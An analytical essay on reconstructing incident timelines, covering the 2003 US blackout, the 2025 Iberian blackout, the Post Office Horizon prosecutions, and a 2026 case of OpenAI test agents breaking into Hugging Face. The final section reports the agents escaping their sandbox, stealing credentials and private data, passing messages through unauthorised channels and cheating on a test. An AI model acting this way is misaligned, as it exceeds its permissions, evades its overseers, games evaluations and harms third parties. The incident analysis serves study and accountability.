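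Investigators can line up recordings like these using a major line trip, much as they used the impact in Tempe, because the trip changes power flows hundreds of miles away. For example, recorders near Niagara Falls registered a brief oscillation when the Sammis–Star line tripped in Ohio and a larger one when another Ohio line, East Lima–Fostoria Central, tripped three minutes later.

The final report still contains a small conflict over that second trip. It gives 16:09:06.3 as the time of the trip but 16:09:05 as the start of the resulting jump in flows on New York's borders. One of the times must be slightly wrong, perhaps because a clock was off or someone read a graph imprecisely. The error doesn't matter here, since the trip caused the jump and so must have come first.

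Physical evidence helped confirm the tree contacts. Relay data gave the approximate location of each fault, and a field team found burnt or felled trees there. The team also checked whether the burns could have come from an earlier fault. The lines had no recorded lasting outages caused by trees since the start of 2001, so the burns probably date from 14 August.

Engineers simulated the grid to check the order of the trips. They first modelled its condition from 15:00 to 16:05:50, then used the final state as the starting point for a second model, which covered the cascade. The second model advanced in steps of a quarter of an electrical cycle, or 1/240 of a second. At each step, it calculated the voltages and flows that would result if lines and generators had disconnected at the times in the reconstruction.

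The order of the trips affects the simulation's results. For example, in the model, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating after Hanna–Juniper locked out. That jump could not have occurred if Star–South Canton had tripped first. When the simulated and recorded values differed too much, the Task Force checked whether a recorder had logged a key event at the wrong time or the team had missed an important one.

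The simulation matched the records closely up to 16:10:40. This is good evidence for the reconstruction, but it isn't fully independent, because the engineers used the recorded times to build the model and reconsidered some of those times when the results didn't fit. A wrong time could also go unnoticed if correcting it would hardly change the power flows.

The simulation could also rule out physical links, but a model of power flows alone would have made the loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio at 14:02 look irrelevant. The loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. However, it stopped MISO's monitoring software from working, because nobody had updated the line's status in the software. MISO therefore lacked a tool that might have helped it warn FirstEnergy.

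In the final report, the investigators gave their best hypotheses for events after 16:10:40 and doubted that anyone could ever prove all of them. Some recorders were too slow, including one Michigan system that stored flows every two seconds and missed the fastest swings. Generator trip times also needed careful interpretation, because a generator logged as tripping at 16:10:43 might have met the condition that triggered the trip several seconds earlier. One large unit was first disturbed at 16:10:37 but did not trip until 16:11:47.

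A more important problem was a handwritten entry in the log of the operator at FirstEnergy's western desk. It mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators couldn't tell whether he wrote it then or later, when he looked back for the last alarm. If he wrote it at 14:14, someone in the room knew of the failure almost an hour before the first major line locked out. His first recorded complaint to the computer staff was at 15:42, which makes it seem more likely that he wrote the entry later, but doesn't prove it.

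The Task Force recommended that regulators require time-synchronised data recorders and set rules for collecting data for investigators after a blackout. A shared clock would have made the 53-minute correction unnecessary and probably prevented the conflict at 16:09, but it would not have shown when the operator wrote his note or what condition had triggered a generator to trip.

### What changed between the two reports

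The Task Force said its later work had not overturned any of the interim report's conclusions, but the final report added a group of causes. After further voltage analysis, investigators found that FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had failed to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was. FirstEnergy had also been operating with voltage limits that didn't reflect what its grid needed.

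The list of broken reliability rules also changed. NERC, the North American industry body that set the rules, dropped two violations and added three, for a total of seven. One new violation was that FirstEnergy's monitoring equipment could not adequately alert its operators to important changes. The final report also corrected smaller details, such as how long parts of the United States had waited for power, which went from two days in the interim report to four.

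These revisions extended the explanation further back in time. In the interim account, FirstEnergy's main failures were its untrimmed trees and its operators' poor awareness of what was happening. The voltage findings added earlier decisions by planners, who had months in which they could have intervened.

### Whether cutting 1,500 megawatts would have been enough

Operators can relieve an overloaded grid by disconnecting some customers, called load-shedding. The Task Force's engineers modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had shed load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped.

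They found that a cut of 1,500 megawatts (MW) would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of its normal level, just above the 95% they considered the minimum for safe operation. The current on Sammis–Star would have fallen from 120% to 101% of its rating. Together, these changes would have raised the apparent impedance, *V*/*I*, and moved the line further from the point at which its relay tripped. With the voltage at Star as a rough guide, the increase would have been about 25%, from 0.908/1.20 to 0.959/1.01.

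The Task Force concluded that the cut could have averted the blackout, but elsewhere in the final report it wrote only that the cut "might have" done so. The weaker wording seems right, because the line would still have been slightly above its rating and several other lines were already down. Still, the finding rests on a model that matched the recorded flows well, and the grid was changing slowly enough during that period to simulate with some confidence.

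A smaller cut would have helped if made earlier. The engineers modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW made before 15:41. They couldn't say that these would have kept the Star–South Canton line from tripping, since it had already touched a tree and was about to do so again, but they would have kept Sammis–Star from tripping later. The time needed therefore depended partly on the cue, because an operator who started late had less time and more customers to disconnect.

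The final report is less consistent about when the cascade became irreversible. One chapter states that shedding load could no longer have stopped it once Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57. The next suggests that automatic load-shedding triggered by low voltage might still have worked at or before 16:09:06, when East Lima–Fostoria Central tripped. The chapters could both be right if equipment could still have acted during the roughly three minutes between those trips, when people realistically could not. FirstEnergy had no such equipment around Cleveland and Akron.

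The Cleveland area did have automatic load-shedding triggered by low frequency, which disconnected about 1,750 MW between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50. The grid could therefore drop more than the required amount in eleven seconds, but it did so about five minutes too late, and the area still lost power.

### Whether the people on duty could have done it

It was physically possible to avert the cascade until at least 16:05:57, but it was practically possible only if the operators could learn what was wrong, recognise what to do and do it in the time left.

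The operators would have had to know that their alarms were dead, and that the Harding–Chamberlin line and then the Hanna–Juniper line were out. They also had to realise that losing one more line could bring down the rest, and that they needed to cut power to customers around Cleveland and Akron. Putting the lines back in service probably wouldn't have worked, since the trees were still there, and changing the output of power plants would not have been enough.

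Most of this information was available. FirstEnergy's computers continued to collect accurate data and pass it to other control rooms, so an operator who knew about the alarm failure could have searched the displays by hand. That would have been slow, because while both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds. FirstEnergy also had a program for testing what would happen if another line failed. A FirstEnergy vice-president first told investigators that the operators didn't appear to have had time to run it after losing the Hanna–Juniper line, then said that "presumably they could have".

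The table shows the intervention window measured from each of six possible cues to 16:05:57. Nobody measured how long FirstEnergy would have needed to intervene, so the margins use two time limits from industry rules as rough substitutes. The reliability council for the north-eastern states and eastern Canada required its members to be able to shed load manually within 10 minutes. NERC gave all operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line.

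| Cue | Window (minutes) | Margin if action takes 10 minutes | Margin if action takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry on the loss of alarms, if written at 14:14 | 112 | +102 | +82 |
| AEP's first call, 14:32 | 94 | +84 | +64 |
| Loss of Harding–Chamberlin, 15:05:41 | 60 | +50 | +30 |
| Loss of Hanna–Juniper, 15:32:03 | 34 | +24 | +4 |
| Supervisor's warning to his manager, 15:45 | 21 | +11 | −9 |
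| PJM's call about Sammis–Star, 15:56 | 10 | 0 | −20 |

With working alarms, the loss of Harding–Chamberlin would have been a clear cue, and a prepared control room should have been able to respond within an hour. AEP's first call was a much weaker cue, because AEP reported that a line had tripped and reconnected, which happens without serious consequences. All FirstEnergy's major lines were still in service at the time. After the call, someone should have checked why no alarm had appeared, but the call was not a reason to disconnect thousands of customers.

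The strongest evidence against FirstEnergy's operators is that they did not act decisively even after 15:45, although the calls kept coming. By then the operator of the Perry nuclear plant had warned that he didn't know how much longer his unit would survive. FirstEnergy's operators rarely told each other what they were hearing. The operator responsible for voltage schedules sat across a hall from those who handled transmission, and they kept separate handwritten logs. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency, and as late as 15:56 its staff thought the main problem was in AEP's territory.

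Even a correct decision at 15:45 might not have been enough. FirstEnergy had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely, and its plan for wider cuts relied on sending people out. It had written that plan for electricity shortages, not overloaded lines. The required cut was about an eighth of the company's load, all from one part of its area. PJM's later call wasn't decisive either, because FirstEnergy was using a higher rating for Sammis–Star than its neighbours were, so a flow that PJM considered an emergency could be within FirstEnergy's limit.

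The people on duty probably could have prevented the blackout if they had learned of the alarm failure before or soon after 15:05. It is doubtful that they still could have by 15:45, when they understood that the system was in trouble. The company as a whole had much more time to act. Its computer staff received pages about the failed servers more than an hour before Sammis–Star tripped, and managers could have had the trees trimmed or installed automatic load-shedding long before August. The Task Force defined causes by asking whose duty it was to prepare for what could go wrong, so most of its findings concern organisations.

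The speed of the relays also limited what anyone could do after 16:05:57. The investigators estimated that if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not tripped so quickly, each overloaded line might have lasted up to 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into an object below. They thought even 15 minutes of stable conditions might have given operators time to recognise the problem and shed load.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

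Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, organised the investigation and separated the facts from the analysis of causes more strictly than the Task Force had. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced a factual report in October, which covered the condition of the grid, the sequence of events and the restoration of power. ENTSO-E left the root causes to the final report in March 2026.

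The factual report's sequence starts at 9:00, according to the preamble quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*. Separating the phases this way lets critics dispute a cause without reopening the order of events, although investigators still have to choose which events to include. The separation may have been incomplete, since Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the final findings confirmed the conclusions of the October report.

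The expert panel needed data from many sources, including power plants, large users of the grid, and the operators of transmission and local networks. Data from equipment manufacturers showed that many inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off at small solar installations because the voltage was too high, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. This could happen even when the voltage on the main transmission lines was within limits, so records from those lines alone would not have explained the shutdowns.

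ENTSO-E (2026) summarises the panel's explanation as a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid drops in generation and power plants disconnecting. In Ohio the voltage had been too low, whereas in Spain it rose and generators disconnected in a cascade.

The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the first generators tripped at 12:32 and that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. If the first of those trips was the operators' cue to act, manual action was almost certainly impossible. Under the stricter of the two American limits, ten minutes, the margin would have been about −8.5 minutes. A seven-minute clock error like the one in MISO's recordings would be several times longer than the whole cascade, so putting these events in order requires far more accurate clocks than ordering the early failures in Ohio.

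If people had any real chance to intervene, it was therefore before 12:32, while operators could still change how they controlled the voltage. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) lists "delayed responses" among the contributing factors. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing. The company was also on the panel, though experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired it. Judging whether its staff had time would require identifying the earliest voltage reading or oscillation that should have made them act, then checking whether the controls available to them could have worked before the first generators tripped.

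## The Post Office Horizon cases: when a log cannot show whether a person or the system acted

In the prosecutions of British subpostmasters, the main question was often whether a person or the computer had taken a particular action. Investigators in Tempe and Ohio disagreed about times and cues but rarely had to ask this. Even if every time in a timeline is correct, it can mislead by attributing to a person something the computer did by itself.

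Subpostmasters run branch post offices, often inside shops they own. From 2000, their branches used Horizon, a sales and accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a judgment on 42 of the convictions that followed, explains how the cases arose. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Subpostmasters couldn't dispute a figure within Horizon and had to telephone a helpline. When auditors found a shortfall, the Post Office often brought a private prosecution against the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

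### A reversal at the Lepton branch

On 4 October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a British Telecom bill of £76.09 with £80 withdrawn from a bank account. Horizon also recorded a reversal, which cancelled the bill payment and treated the money as returned in cash. The Post Office later told the branch to pay £76.09 to correct its accounts, and the branch paid. The postmaster denied reversing anything, and he brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation.

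Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, looked into the reversal early the next year. She began with Credence, the Post Office's own source of branch data (Rose, 2013, *Horizon data, Lepton SPSO 191320*). The entry there gave the postmaster's user ID, a time of 10:37 and the label "existing reversal". Someone has to enter the original transaction number to make that type of reversal, so the postmaster seemed to have done it deliberately. In an email that February, Rose admitted she had been confident that the branch had made the reversal.

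Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, had access to more detailed records and found a different sequence:

1. Horizon saved the transaction as session 537803.
2. Something failed, either the connection or the computer at the counter.
3. The user logged on again.
4. Horizon's recovery process, which tidies up after an interruption, automatically reversed session 537803 and recorded the reversal as session 537805.
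5. Horizon produced a receipt that would have told the user about the reversal.

The reversal presumably carried the postmaster's ID because he was logged on when the recovery process ran. The ID therefore correctly showed whose session it was, but a reader would naturally assume he had made the reversal. The web server's timestamp in the NIST example was misleading in a similar way, because it marked when a request ended rather than when it arrived.

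Jenkins could not establish what had failed. After a lost connection, Horizon should have printed a "disconnected session" receipt, and the clerk should have given the customer the full £80 and explained that the bill was unpaid. Jenkins found no sign of that receipt. He suspected the computer had crashed and restarted, which might have left the clerk unsure what to do, but he had no evidence either way.

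Rose's report also contains a timing error. Its summary puts the bill payment at 10:42 and the reversal that cancelled it at 10:37. The payment must have come first, and the session numbers confirm this. The payment time is probably the wrong one, since Credence also recorded the reversal at 10:37. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about who acted, which depends on the type of reversal, not its time.

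### Credence, the audit spreadsheets and the raw logs

Fujitsu held audit data that recorded every key a user pressed in Horizon. It sent extracts, known as ARQ data, to the Post Office on request. The Lepton reversal looked different in Credence, in the standard ARQ spreadsheets and in the raw logs Fujitsu used to produce those spreadsheets.

| Record | Information about the reversal | Likely reading |
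|---|---|---|
| Credence | The postmaster's user ID and the label "existing reversal" | The postmaster reversed the payment |
| Standard ARQ spreadsheets | A reversal in one file; in another, a new log-on and a recovered session with the same timestamp as the reversal | The system reversed it, if the reader knows to compare the files |
| Raw logs | Confirmation that the recovery process generated the reversal | The system reversed it |

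Rose could see the recovery in the ARQ spreadsheets, but she asked Jenkins whether she would have recognised it if they hadn't already discussed the case. He replied that it might not be easy to recognise from the standard spreadsheet. The Court of Appeal later described the audit data as a complete and accurate record of keystrokes. Even if that is true of all the data Fujitsu held, an investigator with only the standard extract could have blamed the wrong party.

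Rose and Jenkins both believed that Horizon had worked as it should, so the postmaster looked responsible even without a software bug. Rose was concerned that the Post Office used the basic ARQ logs in court. If its staff didn't know which extra reports to request, she wrote, "we would not be giving a true picture". She proposed a separate code for reversals made by the system, and Jenkins thought it would be relatively simple to add a spreadsheet column showing whether a reversal came from the recovery process.

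The warning reached a Post Office lawyer within days, when Posnett (2013), a colleague of Rose's, sent Rose's report to Rodric Williams on 14 June 2013 as a potential issue. In July, Williams (2013) told the company's outside criminal lawyers in *ARQ Report issue* that the ARQ report did not clearly separate automatic reversals from those made by users, and that the Post Office used it in evidence. The emails are now better evidence of these events than anyone's memory. In her *Witness Statement* to the public inquiry, Rose could not recall who had asked for her report or any details of her exchange with Jenkins.

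### Why the Post Office often did without the audit data

The Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon, but obtaining the audit data took time and money. According to the Court of Appeal, the Post Office consulted its own management data instead.

Making routine corrections without audit data is defensible, since few companies would order a full data search over £76.09. Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the subpostmasters' civil case against the Post Office, accepted that the company didn't need audit data for every correction. But he could think of no sensible reason not to consult that data when the Post Office and a subpostmaster disagreed about what had gone wrong. He found the management data confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong.

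The Post Office's assumptions also gave it less reason to look further. It treated an unexplained shortfall as a real loss caused by the subpostmaster's dishonesty or carelessness, and expected the subpostmaster to prove otherwise. In August 2010, Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, called Horizon robust in an internal report and cited the record of prosecutions as support. This was circular, because those prosecutions had relied on Horizon. Ismay also considered an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. If the Post Office appeared to doubt Horizon, he wrote, all its criminal prosecutions would have to stop.

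Fujitsu's staff could be just as unwilling to suspect the software. Around 2000, branches reported "phantom sales", which appeared in their accounts although nobody had made them. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw the phantom transactions themselves. Fujitsu still concluded that operators had made mistakes, a conclusion Fraser later called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

### The High Court's findings on bugs and remote access

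More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and Fraser gave his main findings on the software in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The Post Office maintained throughout the case that Horizon was robust and had not caused any of their shortfalls. It settled shortly before he handed down the judgment.

According to the Court of Appeal's summary of the findings, the evidence established 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had done so with lasting effect. Fraser called the first version of Horizon "not remotely robust". He considered the online version introduced in 2010 slightly better, but found that the Post Office's confidence in its accuracy was not justified before February 2017.

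He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. If Fujitsu inserted a transaction, it would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. An investigator therefore had to consider whether the branch's staff, the software or a Fujitsu employee working remotely was responsible. The Lepton raw logs showed the recovery process separately from the user, but not every remote change was necessarily as easy to identify.

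Staff at both companies had discussed such changes in 2010, when considering how to fix a bug that affected about 40 branches. The bug could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when the branch had a loss or a gain. One option was for Fujitsu to write a correction directly into each branch's accounts. The note for their meeting warned that this could raise questions about tampering and had "moral implications" if the Post Office didn't tell the branches. It also listed the possible effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Fraser concluded that both companies had wanted to keep the bug to themselves to preserve confidence in Horizon.

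Fraser found a "material risk" that Horizon had caused shortfalls of the kind the subpostmasters described, and proof that it had done so many times, but the judgment did not show that it had caused every disputed shortfall. To know what happened at one branch in one month, someone would still have to compare that branch's audit data with the known bugs. The audit data could help show whether the branch should have held as much cash as Horizon had calculated, but it could not prove theft on its own, because Horizon recorded transactions and could not detect a person taking cash from the till.

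### The convictions and the missing disclosure

English law requires a prosecutor to give the accused any material that might reasonably weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence. The duty continues after conviction. Fujitsu kept two kinds of record that could have met this test. It opened a PEAK when a subpostmaster's complaint reached its investigators, and it recorded what it learned in a Known Error Log.

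The 42 people in *Hamilton* were convicted between 2003 and 2013. Some had asked for ARQ data, but as far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office had not disclosed a PEAK or Known Error Log in any of their cases. A defendant who blamed Horizon therefore couldn't show that other branches had reported similar faults, and would have had little idea what to ask for.

In April 2021, the court quashed 39 of the convictions as an abuse of process. According to Guildhall Chambers, its grounds were that a fair trial had been impossible and that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience. Both grounds concern how the Post Office brought its cases, so the court did not need to establish what had caused each shortfall. That might have been difficult by then, because some of the accounts were two decades old.

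### Presuming that the computer worked

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this rule developed. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party relying on a computer document to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it, and the presumption took its place in 2000. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked.

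The main argument for the presumption is practical. Most computer evidence is uncontroversial, and the Ministry of Justice worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. If section 69 came back today, it might cover text messages as well as complex accounting software. In 2022, a justice minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to review the presumption because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)).

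The Horizon cases show how weak that reassurance can be. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs evidence of a fault, and the party bringing the case may control access to it. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* identifies poor disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among lawyers and judges as further barriers. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, used the practical argument against the presumption, asking how computer evidence can remain above the law if it is going to be everywhere (Hansard's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

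Requiring prosecutors to prove reliability would probably have helped but would not have been enough. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that undermined its case, and a company that ignored that duty might also have certified that Horizon worked. In the Lepton case, Fujitsu said Horizon was operating properly, so the evidence could have passed the main test in section 69 and still pointed to the postmaster. A court also has to ask what a log entry means and what other events could have produced the same entry.

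The ministry invited evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including artificial intelligence and accounting systems such as Horizon. The reform would have excluded material that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from mobile phones. That boundary is hard to defend for timelines, because a phone extraction report can depend on software that interprets dates and actions, and may be wrong in much the same way as Credence was at Lepton. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, so simply restoring section 69 would not have satisfied them.

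Reform had stalled by early 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers proposed an amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a campaign group, briefed Parliament on the amendment (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Also in February, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

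The presumption was still in place when peers debated it again on 10 March. A proposed new clause would have abolished it and required court rules giving parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge the reliability of computer evidence. The court could still have admitted challenged evidence if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Beamish, who supported the change, complained that the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category (Hansard).

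### The chances to stop a case before conviction

It makes sense to treat conviction as the irreversible step, even though a court can quash it or Parliament can overturn it. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that Parliament overturned around 900 Horizon convictions at once in 2024. But by the time a conviction is overturned, the person may already have served a prison sentence or lost a business. Three of the 42 appellants in *Hamilton* died before the court heard their appeals.

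A fuller reconstruction could have helped at several earlier stages:

| Stage | Who could have acted | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the helpline | Support staff | Whether other branches had reported the same problem |
| Demand for repayment | Post Office accounting staff | Whether the audit data supported the shortfall |
| Decision to prosecute | Post Office investigators and lawyers | Whether a bug, an automatic process or remote access could explain it |
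| Disclosure before trial | Post Office lawyers | Whether Fujitsu's error records helped the defence |
| Plea or trial | Defence lawyers and the judge | Whether the prosecution had examined the audit data and the error records |

The best time to check the data was probably when the Post Office was deciding whether to prosecute. The stakes were then high enough to justify the cost of obtaining the data, and the Post Office could demand it from Fujitsu, while subpostmasters and their lawyers could only ask for it. If a defendant later pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which someone might have tested the evidence.

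The Post Office usually had time to get the data before it prosecuted. At Lepton, Jenkins had identified the automatic reversal by 30 January 2013, and Rose had answers to her main questions by 13 February. A shortfall that had built up over a trading period of several weeks would have taken longer to explain than one disputed reversal. But unlike the safety driver in Tempe, the Post Office could extend its intervention window by waiting for the data, because it controlled when it prosecuted.

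In some cases, audit data alone would have given an incomplete answer. A branch could not start a new trading period until the subpostmaster declared that its accounts were complete. According to the Court of Appeal, some subpostmasters falsified their accounts to hide shortfalls that they did not accept and could not afford to repay. A log could therefore correctly show that a subpostmaster had made a false entry, but investigators would still have had to find out whether Horizon had created the shortfall that the entry hid.

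The companies had the first signs of a problem with Horizon long before most of the trials. Internal documents from November 2000 onwards show that some Post Office staff believed Horizon was causing discrepancies. By the time of Rose's report in June 2013, the courts had already convicted many of the subpostmasters, although her findings could still have helped in later cases and in appeals against earlier convictions.

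The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The volume concentrated on the harm to victims and their compensation, and left the question of blame for later. Press accounts differ on what the Post Office knew. The Independent reports that some senior people there knew the original Horizon could make errors, while City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and Post Office officials "should have known". Either account would mean that the company had a warning, but only The Independent's would show that its staff recognised it.

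The same dispute now extends to the software that branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly reports that by May 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had sent three convictions involving this older software to the Court of Appeal and was reviewing around 30 more cases. Two of the three depended on a system called Capture. The Post Office's chairman had told MPs that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions together, but the company was contesting all three appeals. In October, the government announced an independent investigation into the older software (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

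## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026: how the account changed in six weeks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were AI models that worked through tasks by themselves, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and it had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took passwords and access keys, and copied some private data and four private code repositories.

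As at the Lepton branch, the first records did not show who had acted. Hugging Face could see thousands of actions but didn't know whose agents had taken them. OpenAI had records of its own agents but did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. Between 16 July and 26 August, the two companies and a team of outside researchers published a series of accounts. The later accounts traced the activity back to the spring, gave a different motive, and revealed that some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

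### Two investigations of one event

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system over a weekend, but the company did not know which model powered it. Staff used AI to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an "AI agent framework".

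OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The account of what happened next comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. (All times are in UTC.) At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. They had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face.

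The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and it said it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were broken into. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

The two matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them. The server name and the storage account were much stronger because each linked the break-in to OpenAI's own incident, so investigators could connect the two events without relying on timestamps.

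OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. It named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", and said the models had been trying to obtain solutions to the ExploitGym tasks. A week later, it corrected its description of the second model, which was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

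OpenAI also said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack. Staff learned of their agents' role in the break-in only through the credentials and Hugging Face's reply. The July statement could easily lead readers to think that the team had caught the agents attacking Hugging Face.

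### From Hugging Face's timeline to the August reports

Hugging Face published its technical timeline in late July, though sources differ even on the date. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 27 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 29 July. The earlier date is probably right, because OpenAI linked to the timeline in an update dated 28 July.

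The timeline covered about 17,600 recovered actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that the agents had used for the attack. The reconstruction spans about four and a half days because the logs included preparations made before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The break-in itself lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so the first notice's description of a "weekend" was roughly right.

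According to daily counts reported by noze, about 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the break-in, and about 7,700 on 11 July alone. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have taken more.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own side on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled the dates from a video of the talk. The new account starts in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the package server, and other agents found them and replied. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. On 4 July they overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw it had found, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

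Three more documents followed on 26 August. OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, published the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, which included the agents' written reasoning.

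| Account | Earliest activity | Agents involved | Motive | Earlier warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | "Over a weekend" | A swarm, with an unknown model | – | – |
| OpenAI, 21 July | – | Two OpenAI models | Obtaining test solutions | – |
| Hugging Face, late July | 9 July | An agent driven by several OpenAI models | Stealing test solutions | – |
| OpenAI's talk, 5 August | May | Agents from several training and test runs | – | Message board and internet access in May; outage on 4 July |
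| OpenAI, 26 August | 20 April | Mainly agents using the research prototype | Cheating on the test | Staff observations in late May; alert on 27 June |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | 8 July for the main message board | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | Learning how the test was scored | Outside their main period of study |

A dash means that the account added little or nothing on that point.

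### When it began, and why

The different starting dates mostly refer to different events. The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and they first reached the internet after the server's repair on 8 July. The April date is for the first file that an agent is known to have written to the package server. Writing that file was not yet an attack. OpenAI calls many of its entries "first known" or "first confirmed", so those dates could still move earlier if an older record is found.

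The events in May could plausibly have contributed to the July attack, even though the July agents could not read the old messages on the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained some of those agents while the first message board and internet access were available. It also found that training had rewarded agents for cheating and for sharing information through unauthorised channels. That training probably made the July behaviour more likely, but the attack might still have happened without the events in May.

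The records of 26 August also conflict on some small points. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilding of the package server under 8 July, but according to the technical report, the rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. The technical report is more likely to be right, because it gives an exact time and because OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, which the summary's own text places after the repair.

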